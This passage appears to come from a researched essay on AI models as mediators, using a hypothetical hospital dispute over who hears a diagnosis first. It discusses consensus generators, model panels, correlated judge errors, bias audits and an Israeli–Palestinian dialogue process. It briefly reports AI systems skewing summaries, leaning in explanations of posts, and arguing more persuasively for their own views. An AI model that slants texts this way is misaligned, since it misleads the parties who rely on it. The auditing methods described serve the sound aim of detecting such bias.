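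Palomo Hernández adds that the machine misrepresents Habermas, after whom it is named. Habermas thinks people who argue with each other have to be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. But he doesn't require them to reach it. In 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable", and he holds that any result must stay open to challenge. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook.

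In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, Henrik Skaug Sætra worries about an "illusion of consensus", in which the machine might find wording that everybody accepts while the underlying tension remains. Sætra notes that the experiments didn't measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed. Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, but people can learn what others think without coming to respect them.

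Some of this criticism applies less strongly to mediation than to democracy. Citizens may want a debate to continue for years, but the hospitals asked for a mediator because they want to agree on a rule, and they can stop debating once they have one. Another of Palomo Hernández's complaints, that the machine uses a utilitarian standard of fairness, is based on a 2022 predecessor that maximized average agreement, whereas the 2024 machine counts rankings.

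The objection still matters when failure would hurt one side more than the other. If the talks collapse and each hospital keeps its own practice, a Side A doctor who regards delay as a violation of the patient's rights at least hasn't agreed to it. A mediator that counts only a signed agreement as success will press both that doctor and Side B's doctors to give way, but perhaps not equally, since a skewed model may treat one side's refusal as principled and the other's as stubborn.

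Tessler and colleagues partly answer the critics. They take "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. So Side B's doctors could accept a rule as a basis for working together without giving up their view of what families owe each other. Common ground can also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y".

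This shows that a mediator of this kind can reveal disagreement, but not that it will. In the Habermas Machine, a draft that ends "but we disagree about who hears first" would still have to win an election against drafts that leave the disagreement out.

### Mapping disagreement

A mediator could also describe the disagreement before anyone drafts an agreement, or instead of drafting one. Pol.is, an online platform for large groups, works roughly like this. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and software groups people who vote alike to show where opinion divides and where it doesn't.

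For the hospitals, a short list might be enough. Both teams agree that nobody should lie to a patient who asks, and that nobody should hear such news alone. They disagree on whether to ask patients about their wishes in advance, and on whom to tell first when a patient hasn't expressed any. This is a much smaller dispute than "patient first" against "family first". Grouping people by their votes could also show both teams that opinions don't divide neatly by hospital.

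*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes combining mapping with drafting. The system would first sort people's contributions into groups without writing any consensus statement. Every later draft would have to represent the main groups, include at least one minority criticism and carry a "tension" line listing the unresolved value conflicts. A draft with the sentence about dignity would then also have to state that the hospitals disagree about what dignity requires when a patient has expressed no wish. The design still needs testing, but it directly addresses the problem of vague agreement.

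Researchers who study deliberation have a measure for this kind of success. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses "meta-consensus" to mean a shared understanding of how people's reasons connect to the policies they prefer. Two people can have it while disagreeing sharply about what to do. The Deliberative Reason Index estimates it by having participants rate a list of considerations, $C$, and rank a list of policies, $P$:

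$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p} \sum_{i<j} \left| \rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j) \right|$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's answers and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. If two doctors' considerations and policy rankings both correlate at −0.4, they disagree about as much on the reasons as on the rule, and the index is 1, its highest value. If their considerations correlate at 0.1 but their rankings at 0.7, they support similar rules for quite different reasons, and the index is −0.2. An agreement that rests on two readings of "dignity" might resemble the second case.

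In disputes between cultures, the index can give a lower score to teams that understand each other perfectly well. Both teams may believe equally strongly that nobody should hear bad news alone, but one may conclude that the doctor should invite a relative in, and the other that the family should hear first. This difference would lower their score.

Mapping isn't neutral either, because somebody has to choose the statements, decide how finely to divide the groups and name them. A skewed model could frame the dispute in one side's terms here too. Pol.is reduces this risk by using participants' own statements, though Tessler and colleagues point out that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind them.

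A map also doesn't give the network a rule. Until it has one, each hospital will probably continue as before, and patients who transfer will find that the practice differs between hospitals. But if the teams have tried several kinds of draft and still disagree about patients who have expressed no wish, the network's managers at least know which question they have to decide.

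## Using several culturally different models

If one model keeps writing drafts that suit Side A, the hospitals could add other models and combine their work. One option is to use models trained in different countries, say one American, one French and one Chinese. Another is to have a single model play several cultural roles in a discussion of the dispute. A third, called modular pluralism, which researchers proposed in 2024, is to train a small model on each community's writing and feed the small models' comments to a larger model that writes the answer.

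A *model panel* helps only if its members differ in ways that matter to the dispute, and where a company trained its model is a poor guide to whether they do. In the interview scripts that Wan and colleagues collected, Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese models, wrote the reporter as an outsider more often in the Chinese scripts than in the American ones. The rates were 45% and 9% for Qwen, and 52% and 21% for DeepSeek.

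*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. People chose between answers that expressed different values, and in every country their choices varied widely. Nearly all the models' answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

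### A debate between cultural roles

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to play five characters: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a public health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each prompt describes the character's life and lists some values. In the first round, every character answers the question alone. In the second, each reads the others' answers and revises its own, following instructions to look for common ground, keep what is distinctive and turn culture-specific details into general principles. A final call to a model merges the five answers into one.

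The benchmark has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and customs. Where single models suggested hotpot or roast chicken, for example, the debate also came up with mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge. A judge can say that an answer favours some region or that it has no cultural bias, and the share with no bias is the "No Bias Rate". Tan and colleagues calculated it in two ways. One averages the verdicts of eight language models that judge separately. The other takes a vote among judges that play cultural roles themselves. These are the results for GPT-4o in English:

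| How GPT-4o answered | Average of eight judges | Vote of judges in cultural roles |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 47.6% | 69.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate without cultural roles | 39.5% | 59.0% |
| Debate with cultural roles | 57.6% | 86.0% |

Ordinary debate did worse than a direct answer, so the roles seem to matter more than the debate itself. In a separate test with a single judge, removing the roles lowered the system's score from 80% to 59%. Adding a third round of debate lowered it from 80% to 64%, which Tan and colleagues attribute to answers losing their cultural detail.

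The size of the improvement is uncertain because the judges disagreed widely. One judge rated 99% of the direct answers unbiased, while another rated only 10% of the same answers unbiased. Four of the eight judges account for nearly all of the gain from debate, and a fifth, DeepSeek-R1, rated the answers worse after debate. The vote gives a clearer result, but its judges play the same sort of roles used to write the answers and may share the same blind spots. Tan and colleagues also ran each test only once.

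The researchers also tested whether prompting in Chinese would offset a Western lean, and found that it mostly shifted the bias towards East Asia. With the ordinary methods, between 38% and 48% of the Chinese answers favoured East Asia, while 8% to 14% still favoured the West. Cultural debate reduced the East Asian share to about 20%. If the hospitals held their talks in Side B's language, they might therefore replace a lean towards one team with a lean towards the other.

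A model can easily answer a question about food without bias by listing dishes from everywhere, but the hospitals need one rule. A debate that turns specific customs into general principles could well end with "support the patient and respect the family". Few judges would call that biased, but it doesn't settle whether the patient or the family hears first.

### Bargaining between national models

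In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, or "regional cultural agent", for each of eight cultures. They chose one country from each of eight regions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. To create the training data, they used a language model to turn World Values Survey questions into about 150,000 written questions and answers, preserving each country's distribution of answers. The approach resembles modular pluralism, except that the agents bargain in pairs instead of advising a larger model.

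The bargaining, which the 2026 version calls Nash Consensus Negotiation, works like this:

1. Each agent starts with a few guidelines, such as "Foster human rights", each with a reason and a description. All of an agent's guidelines have equal weight at first.
2. A program adjusts the weights until neither agent could raise its own score by changing its weights alone. The agents then describe their positions in words.
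3. Each agent looks for gaps and weaknesses in the other's position and writes several new guidelines. It adds the best one if that would raise its score by enough.
4. The second and third steps repeat until neither agent has anything to add.

An agent's score for a guideline has three parts:

$$U = \alpha \cdot \text{Consistency} + \beta \cdot \text{Acceptance} + \gamma \cdot \text{Novelty}$$

Consistency is how similar the guideline is to the agent's starting position. Acceptance is how similar it is to the other agent's current guidelines, counting the heavily weighted ones most. Novelty is one minus its highest similarity to any of the agent's own earlier guidelines, which discourages repetition. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. A program measures similarity by turning the texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists.

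The second step reaches a Nash equilibrium, which is a different idea from the Nash rule for choosing a draft. In general, an equilibrium ensures only stability, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues say it ensures fairness. In a town where small cars always give way to large ones, no driver of a small car gains by refusing, so the custom is an equilibrium. Any fairness in the second step has to come from the scoring formula, which rewards each agent for moving towards the other as well as for staying put.

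The formula is also only a crude measure of what people want. "The doctor must tell the patient first" and "The doctor must not tell the patient first" share almost all their words, so a similarity measure could rate them as similar. In one example, agents for the United States and Iraq discussed whether leaders should publicly criticize another country's immigration policies. Both ended up giving most weight to respect for sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61), and they agreed that leaders should not criticize. One of the agents had already argued for roughly that conclusion, so similar weights don't necessarily mean that both sides conceded equally.

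The researchers compared bargaining with two alternatives on 457 contentious topics. Agents that gave their views but barely interacted stayed close to their starting positions. Agents that debated freely drifted towards the American position, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute to the Western lean of the underlying models. Bargaining produced results about equally far from both starting positions. If each hospital has its own model arguing for it, the model that speaks for Side B may drift in the same way and gradually adopt Side A's view.

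In a version for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added large human studies and again found bargaining more balanced than the competing methods. They also trained models on the negotiations and report that this reduced cultural distances by 95.53% in the best case. But two models can move closer together without moving towards the middle of the map. In the 2025 version, for example, both agents in the pair shown became more traditional after such training.

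### When averaging helps

The appeal of a panel is that one model's mistakes might cancel another's. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ models estimate something, each with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides the total by $n^2$:

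$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

If the errors of $n$ models are independent, their correlation $r$ is zero and averaging shrinks the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$. Otherwise the variance never falls below $r\sigma^2$, however many models are averaged. The models may also share a bias $b$, such as always guessing too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, write the expected squared error as $b^2$ plus this variance. The bias term doesn't contain $n$, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

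Suppose 60% of Side B's doctors would accept a draft, but models tend to guess 50%, with a random error of 10 points on top. A panel does this well:

| Panel | Random error left, in points | Typical total error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Five models, correlation 0.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Any number of models, correlation 0.4 | at least 6.3 | at least 11.8 |
| Five models, independent errors | 4.5 | 11.0 |

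Even five independent models are typically off by 11 points, because they all underestimate Side B's willingness. Adding more models would make the answer vary less but would not correct this shared error.

The same thing happens with the value lean. Five of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the value map, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, come from the United States, France and China, and would look like a diverse panel on paper. In that order, their self-expression scores average

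$$\frac{3.66 + 1.28 + 3.66 + 3.38 + 3.28}{5} = 3.05$$

The average country is at about 0.38. Claude alone is much closer to that than the panel's average is, so adding the other four models would widen the gap. Bringing the panel's average down to 0.38 would take about ten more models at −1, and none of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was below zero.

These coordinates are noisy, and a change of tone moved the models by up to 2.4 units. But even if all five dropped by that much, the panel would average 0.65, still above the typical country. The models' age is a better reason for caution. Four of the five date from 2023 or 2024, and the newest, Claude, leans least, so a current panel might score lower. The average country also isn't a neutral point in the hospitals' dispute.

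### Models that make the same mistakes

Research on panels of language model judges gives an idea of how large $r$ is in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

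$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on roughly a third of the items, and about one in eleven of those unanimous verdicts was wrong. So if every model on a panel approved a summary of Side B's position, that would be weaker evidence than it seems.

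Prompting one model to play several roles probably yields even less independence. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Together, the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although they still did better than any one of them alone.

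Whether these correlations amount to a "monoculture" is open to dispute. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models may fail together because a question is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the correlation that earlier studies had found disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own failures, so their method will count a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much people disagreed and found that it explained little of the panel's shortfall. If every model on the panel finds the family's role hard to understand, the panel will misjudge Side B whatever the reason.

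Combining models helps when their biases point in different directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three judges built on different models had about a third less bias on average than single judges when rating the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Adding more judges brought little further benefit. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar benefit for rough estimates of numbers such as physical quantities or population figures. Averaging 30 answers from one small model raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth only from 31.6% to 33.4%, whereas a group of five different models did better than any of its members.

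For the hospitals, this makes a mixed panel more promising against errors that vary from model to model, such as losing track of who said what, than against a bias that all the candidate models share.

### Stereotypes, seats and rules

Models that don't differ enough can be given different cultural roles, but whoever writes those roles may introduce stereotypes. Tan and colleagues summarize their character from Guangzhou with "social harmony, collective well-being, filial piety, face-saving" and their character from Amsterdam with "individual rights, freedom, rational analysis, utilitarianism". Only the Amsterdam list includes rational analysis, and the Guangzhou list resembles the stereotyped vocabulary that Wan and colleagues found in scripts set in China.

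On a panel like this, the Guangzhou student would probably argue that the family should hear first, and the Amsterdam planner that the patient should. Nobody would speak for the young oncologist on Side B or the nurse on Side A, who each disagree with their own team. Zhang, Chen and colleagues handle this better because their training data include minority answers from each country. But in the negotiation itself, they prompt the American agent to uphold "individualistic values", which pushes it back towards the stereotype.

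Roles can still remind a model of considerations it would otherwise leave out, and the drop in score without them suggests that they do. The problem is treating a role's opinion as the opinion of real people. In the diagnosis case, the hospitals don't need invented characters, because they could give each seat the written statement of one of the doctors or nurses in the talks.

Someone also has to decide how many seats there are and how to divide them among regions. Tan and colleagues give the West one seat in five and give Africa and the Middle East separate seats. Zhang, Chen and colleagues follow the regions of the cultural map, so English-speaking, Protestant European and Catholic European countries get three of the eight seats, while Africa and the Middle East share one, held by Iraq. Both schemes look reasonable, but the West gets 20% of the seats in the first and 37.5% in the second.

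The rule for combining the models' answers also matters. Taking the median of the five self-expression scores instead of the mean would raise the panel's position from 3.05 to 3.38, because the median doesn't depend on how far Claude is from the rest. In the cultural debate, a single model merges the final answers, and its default concepts can return then. If five roles describe illness in five ways, the merging model might still file them all under "patient autonomy". The two hospital teams could settle some of these choices by selecting the panel themselves.

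### A wider slate

A panel can add drafts to the slate as well as produce an average, and a single unusual member can make a difference to which drafts appear. Suppose both teams would most like a draft in which the patient and a chosen relative hear the news together. An ordinary model has a 2% chance of writing it on any attempt, so five attempts produce it about 10% of the time. Replacing one of those attempts with one from a model that has a 40% chance raises the figure to about 45%. In an average, that model would have had only a fifth of the weight.

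A panel of models can produce correct answers that its vote misses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of the exam questions correctly, less than the best model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Nobody can pick out that model in an exam without already knowing the answer, whereas in mediation the two hospital teams can read the drafts and say which ones they could accept.

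Using several models may not be necessary. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model, in one request, for four responses that "represent diverse values". When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. The new request raised this to 60%, and it raised the figure for survival values from 30% to 53%. The models evidently could produce such responses but seldom did so unprompted. For training models on people's preferences, sets written by one model in this way also worked much better than responses collected from 21 models in the usual way.

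This is a good reason to change how the mediator drafts, though the prompts were everyday requests and a language model judged which values the responses expressed. A draft that matches a traditional value may still be one that nobody on Side B wants. A longer list of drafts also makes the method of shortening it matter more. If the panel writes 30 drafts and the hospitals read four, a preference predictor that is wrong about what Side B wants may discard the draft proposing a joint conversation. The hospitals could reserve one of the four places for a draft that each team picks from the full list, or read all 30, which would take an afternoon.

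## Letting the parties audit the mediator

If the hospital teams can pick drafts from the full list, they can also check the rest of the mediator's work. In a *party audit*, the people in a dispute check the mediator's conduct themselves or direct somebody else to do it. Side B's doctors can notice that a summary omits their promise never to lie, even if they have no theory of neutrality, but they have to see the summary first. Some kinds of bias also don't show in any single text.

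| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the summary of one's own side | Missing or distorted points | Distortions that people like, and colleagues' dissent |
| Reading every draft and adding new ones | A slate that keeps to one side's rule | Rules that nobody has thought of |
| Correcting predicted preferences | Wrong ballots in the simulated election | Preferences that the talks have already changed |
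| Comparing approval rates | A text that one side likes much less | Better texts that nobody wrote |
| Rerunning the dispute | Favouritism that shows only over many runs | Anything that stays the same in every run |

### Checks during the talks

Side B's doctors know their own position best, but their approval of the summary may be a weak check because people are surprisingly lenient about machine-written versions of their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

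Other readers, who didn't know which paragraphs came from AI, rated the same writers as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7) in the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. The AI paragraphs were also clearer and more informative, which probably made these changes easy to overlook.

A doctor on Side B could therefore approve a fluent summary that sounds more certain than the doctor is, and Side A would see less room for a deal. It would help if Side A, after reading the summary, told Side B in its own words what it thinks Side B wants, so that Side B could correct that impression as well as the text. Each person should also approve the summary separately, because a team's overall approval could hide the young oncologist's objection. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced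 DeliberationBank, found that summaries under-represent minority views.

Reading the slate is simpler. If all three drafts have the patient hear first, Side B will see that at once and can write a fourth. The teams should also be able to see the drafts the simulated election eliminated. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes a simulator for testing deliberation tools that stores enough information to reconstruct every slate, and a mediator could keep the same kind of record.

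Correcting the predictions would restore some of the influence that Side B loses when the preference predictor is wrong about its doctors. But preferences can change during a dispute. Hale and Gratch asked the sellers in their jersey experiment to divide 100 points among the issues before the dispute and to restate their preferences afterwards. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.58 on average. Some of the difference may come from carelessness, and some from people learning what they care about. The mediator may also have contributed. Gerami (2009), in *Bridging the Theory-and-Practice Gap*, cites interviews in Ontario in which some mediators said that their power included the capacity to shape people's interests and preferences. The hospitals could record everybody's ranking before the mediator says anything, then ask about large changes later.

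The parties can check for equal approval by comparing the two sides' approval rates, but they can learn little from this in a small group. If four of Side A's five doctors approve a draft and three of Side B's five do, one person accounts for the 20-point gap. Telling 80% from 60% reliably takes about 82 people on each side, so the hospitals would have to poll their staffs. Even then, a draft with 90% approval on one side and 72% on the other can look decent if nobody has written an alternative that 84% of each side would accept.

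Zaghouani proposes letting participants object during the process. They could flag any clause that misrepresents them, explain why in up to 100 words, and get two or three alternative wordings. The system would also show which contributions had probably influenced a clause, partly by regenerating the clause without a given contribution. Each person would normally have three challenges per round, and people from under-represented groups would get extra ones.

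Nobody has tested this design. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight after it processed people's critiques, so a team that objects often might pull the text its way even if its complaints are weak. Checking also takes time. Low and colleagues point out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back.

### Running the dispute again

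One transcript can't show that the model favours Side A, because a draft that suits Side A might be a fair response to what the teams wrote. Auditors can rerun the mediation with one thing about the dispute changed and check whether the draft changes too. The biases they can detect this way depend on what they change.

In a *name swap*, the auditors keep every argument and exchange the names. In one run, Side A's hospital argues that patients should hear first and Side B's argues that families should. In the other, the same words appear under the opposite names. If the patient-first rule does better when Side A's hospital proposes it than when Side B's does, the model is favouring Side A's hospital. The auditors also have to remove details that reveal who is speaking, such as a reference to a local holiday.

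Favouritism of this kind is a realistic worry. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI agents favour some items because of where they come from. The researchers tested this by swapping source labels, giving each model four versions of every pair of items. Four versions would also work for the hospitals. Combining two arrangements of names with two speaking orders would separate a preference for a hospital from a preference for whoever speaks first.

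But a name swap can't detect a lean towards individual choice. A model with that lean would write patient-first drafts in both runs and pass, as long as the names didn't affect its drafts. To detect the lean, the auditors need *mirrored arguments*, meaning equally strong cases for the two rules. An even-handed mediator should then favour each rule about half the time.

Such arguments are hard to write. Someone might start with "A patient has a right to hear first, because it is her body" and mirror it as "A family has a right to hear first, because she is their mother". The sentences match, but Side B never based its case on a right, so its argument sounds weaker in Side A's vocabulary. If each team writes its own best case instead, one team may write better than the other.

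The model also can't be trusted to make both sides' arguments equally strong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, so a model that leans towards Side A would probably write a better case for Side A. The hospitals could ask staff from both places to rate a pool of arguments and keep the pairs that both groups considered about equal, though the ratings would still reflect how the raters see illness and family.

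Imperfect pairs are still useful for comparisons. Suppose one model favours the patient-first rule in 70% of runs and another in 50%, on identical arguments. The hospitals would know that the models differ, even if they couldn't say which was neutral. They could compare two sets of instructions for one model in the same way.

### How many reruns it takes

In the name swap, each pair of runs yields two drafts. A judge who can't see the names says which draft is better for the patient-first rule. If the model ignores names, the draft from the run in which Side A's hospital proposes that rule should win half the time. Suppose it really wins 60% of the time. The number of pairs needed to detect this is roughly

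$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. The first sets the risk of finding a lean in an even-handed model at 5%, and the second sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. The square roots measure how much single results vary, without a lean and with one. Pairs in which the judge sees no difference don't count towards the total.

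| Real split between the two outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55/45 | 783 |
| 60/40 | 194 |
| 70/30 | 47 |
| 80/20 | 20 |

The same numbers apply to mirrored arguments if each pair of runs presents the two cases in both orders, and each pair counts as one result for whichever rule its drafts favour overall.

Auditors of a human mediator would have to rely on past cases, each with different people and arguments. But a model can easily produce 388 drafts for the same dispute before the talks begin.

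The runs have to differ, however. With identical prompts and no randomness, 194 pairs might be one pair copied 194 times, so the auditors should vary the wording and order of the statements. If the judge is another model, they should check it too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measures a judge's "swap error", the share of cases in which its verdict doesn't follow the texts when they switch positions. A judge that always picked the first text would have a swap error of 100%. If the auditors showed it drafts in random order, it would pick each side about half the time, and a heavily skewed mediator would look fair.

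Rerunning whole talks is harder because somebody has to play the teams. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used LLM agents to rerun legal disputes, adding or strengthening one cause of conflict at a time. But if models misunderstand Side B, a simulated Side B might accept drafts that its real doctors would reject. Reruns are therefore most reliable for first summaries and first drafts, which need only the teams' real statements.

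The auditors should test the mediator with the instructions it will use when mediating. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain people's posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's prompt for the model. A test of Grok without that prompt could have missed the bias. For the same reason, the hospitals would need to repeat their tests whenever the developer updated the model or anyone changed its instructions.

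### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

The fullest real example of parties checking an AI system's work is a process that ran from April to July 2024, after the attack of October 7th and during the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground*. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society groups. The participants were peacebuilders from those groups, so the process was neither a negotiation between governments nor a poll of the public.

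The organizers recognized three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not have identified fully with either of the others. Each side began with its own dialogue, in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. The Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organizers thought the more powerful side should bear that risk. About 138 people then joined a dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

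Every dialogue followed much the same steps:

1. Representatives of all sides reviewed the questions and messages until they found them acceptable.
2. Participants answered anonymously in their own words and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software estimated the missing votes.
3. A program looked for statements with support on every side. It ranked them by the egalitarian rule, using each statement's lowest rate of agreement in any group. A second method, borrowed from X's Community Notes, rescued statements that a single small subgroup might have sunk.
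4. GPT-4 picked out the distinct ideas and wrote a short version of each, with instructions to keep the participants' words and phrases.
5. Language experts compared the results with the original statements, and representatives of all sides revised them until they considered them fair.
6. Participants voted on the final statements. No AI took part in this step.

The separate dialogues asked people for their "red lines", things the other side must not do if talks were to continue. One of the Israeli group's red lines was justifying the October 7th attack. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the list, there was strong concern that this rule would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. They decided that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes wouldn't. A program that only counted votes would probably have missed this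 problem.

The parties also helped choose the software's settings. Native speakers compared several sets of GPT-4's statements without knowing how the team had produced them, and always preferred the ones from prompts and examples in their own language. In the joint dialogue, the organizers told participants that Google Translate was translating people's statements live.

The process produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84% agreement on every side. No two sides could therefore have differed by more than 16 points on any statement. The top-ranked demand, "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", had at least 92% agreement on every side.

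The groups behind these percentages were small. Of the 71 people who voted on all ten statements, 50 were Israeli Jews, 14 were Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and seven were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Ranking the statements by their lowest rate in any group meant that the 50 couldn't simply outvote the others, but if one of the seven changed their mind, that group's rate could fall from 100% to 86%.

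Konya and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They ran no controlled experiment, so nobody can say how much the reviews or the AI contributed to the agreement. The participants had chosen to take part and already worked for peace, and the wider public may be much harder to bring together. Live translation may have lost meaning, and people without reliable internet access couldn't join. The ranking also tends to place bland statements above concrete ones. Some participants complained that everything moved too fast, and one wanted people to see each other's faces.

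The case still shows that people on opposing sides of a war can review an AI system's questions and drafts without the process breaking down. ALLMEP kept using the approach, and according to its project page, *AI Pulse*, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in a dialogue and follow-up poll in June 2025.

### Whether leaving out a word is neutral

In a footnote, Konya and colleagues explain that they left terms such as "occupation" out of their own text because they wanted any political position in the paper to come from the participants. They recognize that these terms have legal and political significance and are central to many participants' experience.

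The researchers avoided the word "occupation", but it was part of the common ground they found among the participants. At least 92% of every side agreed with one of the participants' messages to the region, "We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion". ALLMEP's page on the same process also refers to "Palestinians from the Occupied Territories", where the paper has "Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza".

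A writer can favour one side by using a contested word or by leaving it out. If one side thinks the word names the problem, a text without it describes the dispute more as the other side would. The researchers' choice was defensible because they announced it, gave their reasons and left the participants' wording unchanged. It would have been much worse for a mediator to silently remove "occupation" from people's statements.

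In the diagnosis case, a cautious model might avoid both "autonomy" and "withhold". Avoiding "withhold" would spare Side B an accusation, but "autonomy" is the name of Side A's main principle. The teams could instead list the words they object to and the words they can't do without, and the model could quote the essential words, attributed to the speaker by name.

### Bias that the parties don't report

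A party audit works only if people notice bias and say so. Garcia and colleagues cite research showing that some disputants consider their mediator unfair but rarely tell the mediator, and very rarely during the session. Doreen's complaint about the attention given to Sheila's stress was unusual enough to merit an article. Garcia and colleagues suggest that future studies show people a video of their own session and have them stop it wherever something seemed wrong. The hospitals could do this with the transcript by letting each doctor privately mark passages that seemed wrong.

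People may also feel that a mediator is neutral when it isn't. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard (2019), in *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session*, surveyed the parties and mediators in 35 real sessions at community centres. The parties overwhelmingly thought their mediator was neutral, and the mediators rated themselves even higher. Parties who felt the mediator had treated both sides equally were more likely to see the mediator as neutral, but that feeling had no significant link to who spoke first or for how long. The sample was small and perhaps unusually satisfied. Still, speaking first can set the terms of a settlement, so people may overlook an important advantage when they judge whether a mediator is neutral.

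*For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. A mediator's draft is a proposal, not a decision, but Side B might still examine a bad draft less critically because an AI wrote it.

The opposite mistake is common too. Committed partisans on both sides of an issue often think the same news report is biased against them. So neither complaints from both hospitals nor silence would prove that the mediator was fair. The approval rates and reruns are useful because they don't depend on anyone's general impression of the mediator.

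Zaghouani warns that people with more time, digital literacy or familiarity with institutions may dominate challenges to the mediator. If Side A has a statistician and writes in its first language, it will find more faults in the drafts than Side B does, and correcting those faults could add to the skew. The network could pay for one auditor who answers to both teams and runs the tests that either team requests.

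Differences of rank within a team are harder to offset. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 Korean participants into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" with a different view. An AI system posted arguments against the majority in some groups, mediated the junior's messages in others, and was absent from the rest. Across all conditions, 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied. When it mediated their messages, they participated more but felt less satisfied and less safe. A junior doctor on Side B might likewise approve a bad summary because a superior already has, so individual approvals should be secret.

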